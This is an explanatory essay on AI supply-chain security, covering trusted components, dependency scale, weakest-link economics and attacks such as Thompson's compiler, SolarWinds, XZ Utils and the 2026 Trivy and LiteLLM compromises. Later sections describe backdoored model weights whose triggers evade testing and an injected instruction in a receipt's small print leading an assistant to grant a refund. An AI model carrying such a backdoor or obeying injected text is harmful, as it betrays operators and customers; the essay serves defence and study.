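# How AI systems fail through the components they trust: poisoned packages, model files and weights, and the defences

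## Trusted components and why one bad one is enough

The AI supply chain consists of the people, data, code, model files, services and hardware that go into building and updating an AI system. Hardly any organisation makes all of these itself. A company that wants a chatbot will usually download a model that somebody else trained, run it on open-source software that strangers maintain, and rent the rest. An attacker who cannot get into the company's own network may still be able to tamper with something the company is about to install. Supply-chain security is the branch of computer security that deals with this risk.

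Governments now publish separate advice on supply-chain risks in AI. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-sealed by agencies of seven other countries, divides an AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Depending on the part, a flaw may expose data, degrade the system or let an attacker run code. One failed part is often enough to make the whole system fail, and the reason has to do with what security engineers mean by a trusted component.

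### Trusted and trustworthy

According to Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, the US Department of Defense uses "trusted" to describe a system or component "which can break the security policy". A security policy is a short statement of what the system must guarantee. Anderson's example is a mail guard, a filter between a Secret and a Top Secret network, where the policy allows mail to travel up to Top Secret and never down. The guard is trusted in this sense because mail can travel down if it fails, whether or not anyone considers it reliable.

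He also gives a civilian example. A patient trusts a doctor with medical records because the doctor has them and could leak them. The patient does not, in this sense, trust a stranger who doesn't have the records, however honest the stranger may be. The patient is equally exposed whether they chose the doctor carefully or live on an island with only one.

A component that deserves to be trusted is usually called trustworthy. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, credits the distinction between trusted and trustworthy to the National Security Agency (NSA). His example is an NSA employee caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat, who is trusted but not trustworthy. Anderson defines a trustworthy component as one that won't fail, which is hard to apply because nobody can establish that beforehand. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, describes a usage from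 the 1980s, when engineers reserved the word for components that came with evidence of good behaviour. This is more practical because a buyer can demand evidence. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter, likewise asks for a compelling basis for believing that a system does what its users expect and nothing else. A trusted component is therefore one whose failure can break the security policy, whether or not it deserves to be relied on, and a trustworthy component is one backed by good evidence that it will behave as the system assumes.

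People who know the two senses of "trusted" still blur them. The Australian guidance recommends getting data and models from "trusted and reputable" providers, which is sensible advice in the everyday sense. In the engineering sense, a company trusts every provider whose model it loads, reputable or not. Gollmann objects to the term for roughly this reason. Calling code "trusted" because it runs with high privileges suggests that somebody has found it safe.

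All the trusted parts together make up the trusted computing base. The term comes from the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, the Defense Department's standard of the 1980s. Gollmann quotes the standard as defining the base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that enforce the security policy. For AI systems, it works better to widen the definition slightly to all the hardware, software and data that must behave correctly for the policy to hold, since a model is mostly data. Gollmann remarks that a trusted computing base requires trust rather than guaranteeing it.

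The definition is useful mainly because it limits what reviewers have to examine. Anything outside the base can misbehave without breaking the policy, so they only need to check the base for that purpose, and engineers have a reason to keep it small. *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008), a blog post about a minimal operating-system core, puts the security-critical code at as little as 20,000 lines and argues that a base that small will contain fewer faults than one of several hundred thousand lines. The post promotes the writer's own company, so its figures deserve some caution, but the argument from size does not depend on the product, because a reviewer can read 20,000 lines.

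Drawing a system's boundary in the wrong place is a common mistake. Anderson lists six meanings of "system", from a single product up to the product together with its infrastructure, applications, staff, management and customers. Vendors and evaluators tend to focus on the narrower meanings, although businesses depend on everything the broader ones include. He has seen systems pass certification because the hardware was sound and then break badly when a particular application ran on them.

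### A support assistant and its parts

Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. Its security policy has three rules: each customer may see only their own records, the company's keys and passwords stay inside the company, and the assistant promises refunds only within the company's terms. The retailer's engineers assembled the assistant from the parts below and wrote little of it themselves.

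| Part | What it does | What it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Supplies the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour; the retailer downloaded them from a public hub | Any answer, including what the assistant reveals from a record in front of it and what it promises |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights that fits the base model to support work | The same as the base model, from a much smaller file |
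| Tokenizer | Cuts text into numbered pieces for the model and turns the model's output back into text | What the model receives and what the customer reads |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the text the model reads; it is a small program that ships with the model | The instructions the model works under, which it can add to or drop |
| Inference server | Loads the files above and runs the model | Every conversation on the machine, and the machine itself |
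| Gateway library | Passes requests to the retailer's model or to rented ones; holds the API keys, secret strings by which paid services recognise the retailer | The keys, and every conversation that passes through |
| Build pipeline | Tests, scans, packages and publishes the software automatically | Everything above, because it can replace any of it |
| Vulnerability scanner | Compares packages in the pipeline with lists of known flaws | The release, by passing a bad package; also whatever its own credentials open |

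A component is trusted with respect to a particular rule. A base model's weights cannot read a password off a disk, but they determine what the assistant tells a customer, so the model can break the first and third rules without containing a line of malicious code. The gateway may have no influence on the quality of an answer, but it holds everything the second rule protects. An inventory that only marks parts as critical or not critical does not show which rules depend on each part.

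The pipeline is the part with the widest reach. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that such pipelines hold credentials for package registries, model registries, container registries and production clusters, often in a single system. They also describe compatibility requirements that no installation tool enforces. An adapter works only with the exact version of the base model it was trained on, and its behaviour with any other version is undefined. A tokenizer's vocabulary must match the model's. So the retailer trusts its parts to be compatible as well as free of malicious content, and it could break the third rule with a well-intentioned update.

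### Trusting the suppliers' suppliers

The retailer picked eight parts but relies on many more. The gateway library uses other packages to send web requests, write logs and parse files, and those packages use others in turn. In Python, the language of most AI software, an imported package runs inside the program that imports it, with the same access to memory, files and the network. A parsing package five steps down the chain, which nobody at the retailer has heard of, can therefore read the API keys too.

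This is transitive trust, in which relying on a component means relying on its suppliers and on their suppliers. The suppliers include the people who can publish a new version and the machines that build it. In early 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM, a gateway library, in a similar way, through a compromised dependency in its build pipeline. The name "transitive trust" invites the confusion that Gollmann complains of. The retailer may have good reason to think highly of the gateway's developers and no opinion of the people those developers rely on, but it is exposed to both.

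Some of the chain is hard to list. Engineers usually ship AI software in container images, files that bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and they usually build one image on top of another. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that an image's dependencies include those of every layer, and that no single manifest lists them all. When the chip maker Nvidia patches one of its base images, it changes the environment of every training job and server built on that image.

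Organisations tend to find out about hidden dependencies when one fails. Anderson recounts that after the WannaCry malware infected machines at several British hospitals in May 2017, the hospitals shut down their networks to contain it. They had standby generators but no standby network, and they found that they also had to close their accident and emergency departments, because X-rays now reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town.

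Cesarano and Monperrus tried to measure how long the chains get in AI. They listed the roles that software plays in an AI system, from data collection to serving, and used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each role. They kept the 48 projects whose use in production was documented by a primary source, such as an engineering blog. They fixed each project at a released version and used its language's own package manager to work out what would be installed.

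The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, for a total of roughly 392 million. For every line in the projects they chose, operators also take on nearly four lines of dependency code. Shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, accounts for 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines and for most of the indirect packages.

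These figures describe a reference stack, and the retailer would run only a fraction of it. A support assistant does not need a training orchestrator, for example. Not all installed code is trusted code either, since some never runs and some runs where it can do little harm. The count also leaves things out. It does not follow indirect dependencies for C and C++ projects, and it omits things a program needs only at run time, such as graphics drivers. Because it covers only software packages, it also omits weights, adapters and templates. The figure of 11,508 is therefore a poor measure of one company's trusted computing base, but it seems to be solid evidence that an AI operator relies on far more code than anyone there has read.

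The operator could not buy the missing evidence either. The 2008 post on microkernels cites an industry estimate of $10,000 per line for evaluation at the highest grade of the Common Criteria, the successor to the Defense Department's standard. At that price, evaluating 392 million lines would cost nearly $4 trillion. Nobody proposes to do this, and its writer doubts that the evaluation proves much.

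### The arithmetic of many components

Suppose a system has n trusted components, each of which fails in a given year with probability p, independently of the others, and suppose the failure of any one breaks the security policy. One component gets through the year with probability 1 − p. All of them get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails, and the system with it, is therefore

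1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 200 components has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%, even though each is very reliable by most standards. Over three years at the same rate, it rises to about 45%. To hold the yearly risk at 1% with 200 components, the retailer would need each to fail no more than about once in 20,000 years. Cutting the number of components to 100 lowers the yearly risk from 18% to 9.5%. When failure probabilities are small, halving the count reduces the risk about as much as halving the failure rate, and it may be much easier.

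No one has measured p, the chance that a single component fails, for the components of an AI system, and 0.1% is only an illustration. With that figure, the chance that at least one of the 200 components fails is between 0.1%, the chance for a single component, and 20%, the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the components fail independently. If supposedly independent components tend to fail together for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure, the chance moves towards the lower end of that range, so assuming independence overstates how often the system breaks. However, the bad years are then much worse.

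The larger problem with the formula is that it describes accidents, whereas an attacker chooses which component to compromise. If any one will do, the attacker can choose the one that takes the least money and effort. For example, if the costs of compromising 200 components are each equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and $1 million, the average is $500,000, but the expected cost of the cheapest is $1 million divided by 201, or about $5,000. Doubling the cost of compromising the other 199 would not make the attack more expensive.

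Attackers first have to find the component that is easiest to compromise, and they may search badly. But many systems share the same packages, so attackers who don't care which company they compromise can use the same work against all of them. Cesarano and Monperrus make this point about the shared infrastructure in their stack, where one compromised package can affect data pipelines, training and serving at the same time. An operator can therefore learn something about the risk of accidents from the average quality of a system's components, but very little about the risk of attacks.

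### The weakest link, and who under-invests

Economists found the same structure in their study of public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone whether or not everyone contributes. A dyke that several landowners maintain protects the land behind it only as well as its lowest stretch, although the textbook assumption was that contributions to public goods add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to a 1983 paper, writes the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is individual i's contribution and X is the amount the community gets. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies the idea to computer systems and separates three cases, in which reliability depends on the total effort of the people involved, the lowest effort (the weakest link) or the highest (the best shot).

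Varian lets each person's effort depend on that person's own benefits and costs as well as on what the others do. Who under-invests in the weakest-link case then follows from a little algebra. Let v be what a party gains if the system holds and c what a unit of effort costs that party. Let P(x) be the probability that the system holds when the lowest effort is x, with each further unit adding less than the one before. Left to itself, a party wants effort to rise to the point where one more unit only just pays, that is, where v·P′(x) = c. Parties with a high ratio of v to c want a high level and parties with a low ratio want a low one. But effort above the lowest level in the group buys nothing. So the level can settle no higher than the party with the lowest ratio wants. (It can settle lower, because nobody gains by moving up alone.)

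Suppose that effort x gives a probability P(x) = 1 − e^(−x) that the system holds. The retailer has v = 100 units at stake, the volunteer who maintains a small parsing package has v = 2, and each unit of effort costs either of them c = 1. Each party's preferred level of effort then gives a probability of 1 − c/v that the system holds. That is 99% for the retailer but only 50% for the maintainer, and 50% is the most that either of them gets. A single person who bore both sets of costs and benefits would choose 98%.

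The retailer in this example would benefit from more effort by the maintainer, but not from more effort of its own. Raising both to the 98% level costs about 6.5 units in total, and the retailer alone gains 48. Paying for the maintainer's security work, or doing that work for the maintainer, is therefore much better for the retailer than further hardening its own systems. The example depends on the retailer having much more at stake than the maintainer, which is plausible wherever a company earns money from a package that its author gives away.

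The maintainer in the example takes little care because they have little to lose, which is different from free riding. A free rider relies on other people's effort and enjoys the result, which is impossible when the result is no better than the free rider's own contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argue that free riding should be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule, and their experiments, in which the players moved in sequence, strongly confirmed this. It is unclear how far this result applies to software, since a company can seldom observe how much care went into a package five steps down its dependency chain, and the maintainer may not know that the company exists.

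### When one bad component is not enough

Both the formula and the weakest-link rule assume that each component can break the system by itself, but many cannot, for one of two reasons.

A bad component may lack the authority to break a given rule. Gollmann notes that a flaw in code with system privileges may let an attacker take over the whole machine, while the same flaw in code with few privileges has less serious consequences. He mentions the Java sandbox, which denies a program most of the machine's resources. The retailer could similarly run the tokenizer and the chat template in a process that has no network connection and cannot see the API keys. A malicious tokenizer could still break the rule about refunds by garbling an answer, but it could not send a key to anyone. It would therefore no longer be part of the trusted computing base for the rule about keys, and n would not include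 it. The formula should count only the components with enough authority to break a given rule, which may be far fewer than a package manager installs.

Another check may also stand between the component and the harm. Anderson's sample security policy requires two managers to authorise every transaction above $1 million, so one crooked manager is not enough. If each manager fails independently with probability p, the chance that both fail is p², which is one in a million when p is 0.1%. This is Varian's best-shot case rather than his weakest-link case, because one honest manager can block the transaction. Even a check that catches only nine in ten component failures before they do damage cuts the retailer's 18% to about 2%.

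A check has to be in the right place. The retailer's scanner reads packages before a release, so it may stop a bad package, but it can't stop a bad answer from the model an hour later. The check must also not fail for the same reason as the component behind it, or the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. And a check often needs authority of its own. If the scanner runs with the pipeline's credentials, it is another trusted component, so installing it raises n by one while lowering the effective p of the rest. On the figures above, a scanner that catches nine failures in ten is worth having unless its own chance of failure is above about 16%. For a scanner that catches one in a hundred, the limit is 0.2%. Those thresholds hold for accidents, but against an attacker who chooses the target, the retailer would also want to know whether the scanner is now the easiest way in.

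## Why the failure goes unnoticed

The damage from a failed component depends partly on how long the failure lasts. If the retailer's inference server crashes, customers complain within minutes and an engineer restarts it. But nobody has a reason to investigate if the server keeps answering while it copies every conversation to a stranger. This is a silent trust failure, in which a trusted component stops behaving as the system's designers assumed and no check reports it.

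### Where the checks are

Checks cost money and slow a system down, so engineers put them where they expect trouble. The retailer filters what customers type because some will try to trick the assistant into giving them a refund. It probably doesn't compare the tokenizer's output with the original text, because it has no particular reason to suspect the tokenizer. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but an attacker who has compromised the tokenizer is already past most of the checks.

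Engineers also treat the output of trusted components as evidence about the rest of the system. When the scanner lists no known flaws, the pipeline publishes the release. When the server's log shows no unusual connections, the engineer on duty concludes there were none. If an attacker controls the scanner or the logging code, this evidence is worthless, but it looks the same as it did before the attack.

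A careful attacker also leaves the component's normal function intact. If the retailer's tokenizer still splits text correctly, the retailer sees no reason to replace it. Most tests check that a component does what it should. Testing that it does nothing else is much harder, because there is no limit to what else it might do.

Operators may take comfort from a long record without incidents, and a little algebra shows how much comfort is justified. Let p be the probability that an attacker has compromised a component, and d the probability that a compromise would have raised an alarm by now. If there has been no alarm, the probability of a compromise is

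p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a component has a hidden problem. If a year of use would reveal the problem 90% of the time, a year in which nobody detects one lowers that probability to 0.01%. If a year of use would reveal it only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.095%. A year without a detected problem is therefore good evidence against crashes and wrong results, but almost no evidence against a failure designed to go unnoticed. Operators rarely know the detection rate, and they may overestimate it because they remember only the failures they noticed.

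### Thompson's compiler

Thompson gave the classic demonstration in his Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates source code, which people write and reviewers normally read, into the binary that a computer runs. Thompson's C compiler was itself written in C, so building a new version required the existing one.

The attack works because a program can print an exact copy of its own source code along with any amount of other code, and because a compiler binary can contain information that has disappeared from the compiler's source. Thompson illustrates the second point with the vertical tab, which C programmers write as \v and computers store as the number 11. Somebody first has to write 11 in the compiler's source. After installing the compiler built from that source, they can replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler already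 translates \v as 11. Each later compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, though the number no longer appears in the source.

Thompson combined these facts in three steps.

1. He changed the compiler so that it checks whether it is compiling login, the Unix program that asks for passwords. If so, it adds code that also accepts a password known to the attacker. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the change.
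2. He added a check for whether the compiler is compiling a compiler. If so, it inserts both checks into the new one by the self-copying technique.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and restored the original source.

Anyone who now rebuilds the compiler from its clean source gets a compromised compiler, which then builds a compromised login program from clean source. A reviewer could read every line of both sources and find nothing wrong.

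In 2023 Thompson sent the original code, 99 lines and a 20-line script, to Cox, who had asked for it. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) ran it on an emulator of the old system. Cox installed the altered compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and could still log in as administrator with the secret password. The backdoor does nothing when a user asks the compiler to print its intermediate text, where a programmer might have noticed the insertion.

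The demonstration proves that reading source code cannot establish what a program does if a compromised tool may have turned that source into the binary. Thompson's broader moral, that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves, goes further than the demonstration supports. The binary still contains the malicious code that is missing from the source, and in Cox's run the altered compiler was 12,918 bytes, compared with 10,724 for the clean one. Cox describes a defence called diverse double-compiling, which compares the suspect compiler with an independent one. The attack is also fragile because it searches for particular lines of text, so a routine rewrite of those lines would have stopped it. Thompson added that such a flaw would be almost impossible to detect in microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's instructions, but he did not demonstrate this.

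People did notice something wrong with the real compiler. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy it and watched what happened. According to Cox, who compared several retellings, the group saw that the compiler grew every time it compiled itself, because a bug added a stray byte. They ended up with a clean compiler. Thompson recalls that they broke the backdoor without working out what it was.

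### SolarWinds

In 2020, attackers used updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program, to get into the networks of US government departments and large companies. SolarWinds' lawyers dated the earliest known intrusion to January 2019 in their answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (Merrigan and Phillips, 2021). According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders put test code in an October 2019 Orion release to see whether they could insert a backdoor without setting off alarms or alerting the developers. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* reports that the attackers began adding the real backdoor, called Sunburst, to builds on 20 February 2020 and removed it from the build environment in June.

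The attackers never changed Orion's source code. SolarWinds reported in a later update that the attackers' tool ran inside the automated build environment and inserted the backdoor during the build. The build environment had the same role as Thompson's compiler, and Orion's developers could have reviewed all their source without finding the backdoor. Checking the vendor's digital signature would not have protected customers either, because a signature shows who issued a file, and SolarWinds had issued this one.

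Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded an affected version. The company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them, because some never installed the update, some ran it on servers without internet access, and the attackers ignored most of the rest. SolarWinds has an interest in reporting a low number, though it says government estimates agree with its own.

One of the victims, the security company FireEye, found the backdoor. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the discovery began in late November 2020 with an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Employees often register a second phone when a popular new model comes out, and Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes him as calling the alert a "severity-zero alert". FireEye asked the employee, who had not registered the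 phone. More than 100 people then worked on the investigation for weeks. After exhausting virtually every other lead on how the attackers got in, they took the Orion software apart and found the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

Several other capable teams had investigated Orion servers much earlier, but none concluded that the vendor's own update was malicious. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) summarises WIRED's reporting that the Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion in late May 2020 but did not grasp its significance. Two security firms also traced suspicious activity to Orion servers, Volexity at around the same time and Palo Alto Networks in September, according to further WIRED passages reproduced by ReversingLabs, a software-security company.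 SolarWinds itself investigated a customer's report with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause. Some of these accounts may describe the same incident.

Certification did not help either. Merrigan and Phillips wrote that earlier versions of Orion had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but that SolarWinds had not submitted the compromised ones. An evaluation can take up to a year, so only some versions go through it. They did not believe an evaluation would have found the backdoor anyway, because evaluation at Orion's level does not include deep penetration testing.

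### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a compression library found in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it alone for years as an unpaid hobby. The attackers wanted to reach OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not use XZ itself, but several Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, modify OpenSSH to work with the service manager systemd, and systemd's library loaded XZ. On those systems, OpenSSH therefore depended on XZ even though its developers had never chosen to rely on it.

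Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in a harmless patch. More useful patches followed. In the spring of 2022 other accounts, probably fakes, began to complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project, and they continued after he mentioned his long-term mental health problems. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they built their first release and arranged for Google's automated bug-finding service to send its reports to them. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) analysed 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages and found that by 2023 the attacker was doing most of the maintenance, including translations and the build system, so most of the trust rested on real work.

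On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package published the next day but not in the public repository. Reviewers had little reason to find this odd, because release packages routinely contain extra generated files.

Symptoms appeared almost at once. Users of the Gentoo distribution reported crashes on the day of the release, though Cox attributes these to a real bug in a related feature. On 4 March, memory errors in the backdoor's entry point began to appear in Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan published a decoy fix, then quietly replaced the backdoor files to remove the real cause. This worked, presumably because the maintainer is the natural person to ask about an error in a library.

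Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He first suspected Debian, the distribution he was using, then traced the problem to XZ. He reported it privately on 28 March and publicly the next day, adding that he was not a security researcher.

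### How much depended on luck

| | SolarWinds Orion | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| First known activity by the attackers | January 2019 | October 2021 |
| Backdoor first released | March 2020 | 24 February 2024 |
| Discovery | December 2020 | 28 March 2024 |
| Time from release to discovery | About nine months | 33 days |
| Exposure | Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it; SolarWinds estimates that fewer than 100 were hacked | Mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions |
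| First clue for the finder | A second phone on an employee's account | Logins that took half a second longer |

Przymus and Durieux write that luck helped Freund, and this seems fair. He had to be running pre-release software and to care about a half-second delay, which came from a slow step that the attacker might have been able to speed up. But Freund was not the only obstacle to the attack. The memory errors had already drawn attention, and on 5 March systemd's developers had merged a change that would have removed the link between OpenSSH and XZ, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. Cox thinks this would have defeated the attack in later versions. The change might have come too late for some distributions, since Przymus and Durieux say the attacker was aiming at a Red Hat release due at the end of April.

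FireEye depended less on luck. It routinely followed up trivial alerts and had people who could reverse-engineer a large commercial product. Most victims had neither advantage, and Mandia testified that they had no idea anything was wrong until someone told them. According to The Record, Senator Mark Warner said the intrusion would still be undetected without FireEye. Nobody can test this, but the earlier near misses suggest that someone else might eventually have found the intrusion, and that it could have taken a long time.

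Both discoveries began with a side effect, as with Thompson's growing compiler, rather than a check on the compromised component itself. In each case, someone then put far more effort into investigating the side effect than it seemed to deserve.

### Why machine-learning components are quieter

A compression library must return data unchanged after compressing and decompressing it, and a test can check this to the last bit. But the retailer cannot write down the correct reply to every message a customer might send, so there is often no exact answer to compare the assistant's reply with.

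Operators also expect a model to make mistakes. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and gives a bad answer in 2% of them, or 2,000, for ordinary reasons. If these errors occur independently, the monthly total will typically vary by about 44 in either direction. A backdoor that caused 20 more bad answers would be indistinguishable from this variation. Even an engineer who read one of the 20 would probably attribute it to the model's ordinary unreliability.

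Ordinary tests sample ordinary inputs, so they are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger appears in a fraction q of messages, the chance that a test set of n messages contains it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a trigger found in one message in a million and a test set of 10,000 messages, this is about 1%. An attacker can make the chance practically zero by choosing a phrase that no customer would type by accident. A good test score then shows only that the model works on inputs like those in the test, which the attacker did not intend to affect.

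Tampered weights may also lack the side effects that exposed the older attacks. Thompson's compiler got bigger and the XZ backdoor slowed logins, because both added instructions. Changing the numbers in a weights file need not change its size. A standard model also does essentially the same amount of arithmetic for each piece of text whatever those numbers are, so the change would not cause a delay like the half second Freund noticed.

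The forum post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* applies the argument of *Reflections on Trusting Trust* to neural networks. It argues that anyone who can write to a network's weights can make them carry out a function of their choice. A skilled engineer can find a compiler's backdoor by reading its machine code, as the post points out, but nobody can yet tell what a large network does by reading its weights. The post includes no experiment, and how much inspection can reveal without a full reading of the weights is a separate question.

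A model may also pass a problem to other parts of the system. If a customer uploads a photograph of a receipt, one component may read the text off the image and the assistant may take that text as a description of the purchase. If the small print contains an instruction to approve a refund, the assistant may follow it, because nothing marks the text as coming from a stranger. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls this trust inheritance, meaning that a later stage accepts the output of an earlier one without checking it independently. It catalogues 41 patterns of risk, most of them backed by tests on language models. In these tests, a model would decode or infer a request from indirect cues and then treat its own inference as though somebody had authorised it. In several settings, the configurations that were better at working out hidden meanings were also more likely to act on them.

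Schwarz's study makes it plausible that pipeline stages pass material on unchecked, but leaves open how often this does harm. He worked alone and tested four models over three weeks in August and September 2025, using text-only sessions at default settings. The models' makers have since released newer ones. He did not connect the outputs to any tools, so the tests show how a model handles text it has interpreted, but not whether a compromised component would escape notice in a working pipeline. He also excluded poisoned training data. He proposes that systems label text by origin and check again before acting on it, but has not yet evaluated his design for doing so.

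### Is the pattern only hindsight?

"Systems fail through the components they trust" is true by definition, because any component that breaks the security policy counts as trusted. Anyone who looks back at a breach will therefore find a trusted component behind it, so SolarWinds and XZ cannot count as evidence for the claim.

A related claim, which could be false, is that people scrutinise a component less the more they trust it, where "trust" means their confidence in it before anything has gone wrong. If the claim is true, then among components that could do equal harm, people do less checking of the ones they feel confident about, so faults in those last longer. The claim would be false if organisations paid the closest attention to whatever they rely on most, as they are supposed to do with a trusted computing base.

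The XZ case gives the claim some support, because confidence in one contributor changed over time and the checks changed with it. In early 2022 Collin reviewed and merged Jia Tan's patches himself. A year later, Jia Tan was merging code, building releases and receiving the bug reports. On the day of Freund's announcement, Delalande (2024) replied that he hoped recent changes to the Linux kernel involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. By then Arch Linux had stopped using the release package and was building XZ from the repository. People's confidence in the released files fell between 27 and 29 March, although the files had not changed. Cox wrote more generally in a 2023 post that "approximately no one checks" whether the binaries they receive match the published source, though this is an experienced engineer's judgement and not a measurement.

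However, neglect may explain XZ about as well as confidence does. Przymus and Durieux describe a quiet project with one developer and around ten active people in its chat channel. Most of those who depended on XZ had probably never thought about it, let alone decided it was safe. Orion fits the claim less well. It had been through certification, and several teams examined Orion servers in 2020 but had trouble interpreting what they saw. Confidence in the vendor may have made the right interpretation harder to reach.

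The known attacks are also a selected sample. Both are famous because they got through and somebody then found them. When a reviewer stops an attack on a well-guarded component, there is no breach to study, and attacks that nobody has found are missing too. Cox remarks that there are far fewer problems than one would expect from people's careless habits, and infers that their defences must be better than they seem. That may be right about attacks that do visible damage, but the scarcity of known problems is weaker evidence about quiet attacks, for which d in the earlier formula is small.

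The claim seems fairly plausible for people, since a contributor with a good record tends to get less review, but it has been poorly tested for components. Researchers could test it by choosing a few hundred packages, recording how confident users are in each one and how much review each release gets, and then measuring how long faults in each one last. They would have to record users' confidence before anyone knew which packages had failed.

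## Packages, scanners and build tools around the model

Most of the software around a model comes as packages that strangers publish. In March 2026, attackers altered a security scanner, used it to steal passwords from the companies that ran it, and poisoned a library that many AI systems depend on with some of those passwords. The attack took advantage of how a package gets from its author to the machine that runs it.

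### From a maintainer's account to running code

A maintainer usually keeps a project's source code on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. To release a new version, the maintainer starts the project's build pipeline, which uploads the finished package to a registry, a public store that anyone can download from. Python's main registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript's is npm. The retailer's pipeline then downloads the package and everything it depends on from the registry, and installs them.

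The registry accepts an upload from anyone who presents the right credential, often an API token that works like a password. It doesn't require the upload to match the source code on GitHub, so a thief with the token can publish a new version without touching the source or the pipeline. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says these tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one well after stealing it.

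PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day. Most of the malware on it comes in new packages, some with names that resemble popular ones, and the attacker has to get somebody to install them. An attacker who puts malware into an already popular package doesn't have to do this, because many machines fetch the latest version automatically.

The code in a malicious package may run when a program imports the package, but it can also run earlier. An npm package can run a script during installation. A Python package can install a start-up file, with the extension .pth, that Python executes whenever any Python program starts, even one that never uses the package. An engineer who installs a package to inspect it may therefore run the malicious code before inspecting it.

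### How attackers altered Trivy

Trivy is an open-source vulnerability scanner owned by Aqua Security. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured automated job in Trivy's GitHub project in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. Trend Micro quotes Aqua as saying the attackers may also have seen some of the new credentials.

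Many pipelines run Trivy through a small wrapper program on GitHub and specify the wrapper's version by its tag, a label attached to a particular state of the code. Anyone with enough access to the project can move a tag to different code. On 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the main wrapper's 77 version tags to malicious code, along with all seven tags of a second wrapper. They also published a malicious build of Trivy itself, version 0.69.4. A pipeline that requested the same wrapper version as before could now receive malicious code, even though its owners had changed nothing.

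The attackers forged the changes fairly carefully, copying the author, date and message of each original so that the project's history looked normal at a glance. Someone who looked harder could have seen that the copies lacked the GitHub signature on the originals, or that a change dated 2021 was based on code from March 2026. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers locked the releases after altering them, in which case the badge was correct but meant only that the malicious version could no longer be changed.

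The altered wrapper ran about 100 lines of credential-stealing code before running the genuine scanning code. The malware collected cloud keys, login keys and access tokens from the pipeline and sent them to the attackers. Engineers still got the scan report they expected, with no sign of the theft.

Aqua Security says its team contained the attack about three hours after it began. But according to its own list of exposure times, the main wrapper remained dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, about 12 hours after the start. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy as container images.

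The malware contains a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua Security notes that the label could be false but finds it plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* (Hartman and Johnson, 2026) traces the attacks that followed. On 20 March, a self-spreading program used stolen npm credentials to infect at least 66 npm packages. On 23 March, the attackers hijacked tools belonging to Checkmarx, which makes another scanner, and on 24 March they reached LiteLLM.

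### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway library like the one the retailer uses. It works with more than 100 model providers, and a typical installation holds a key for every provider the company pays. Hartman and Johnson report that the security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors.

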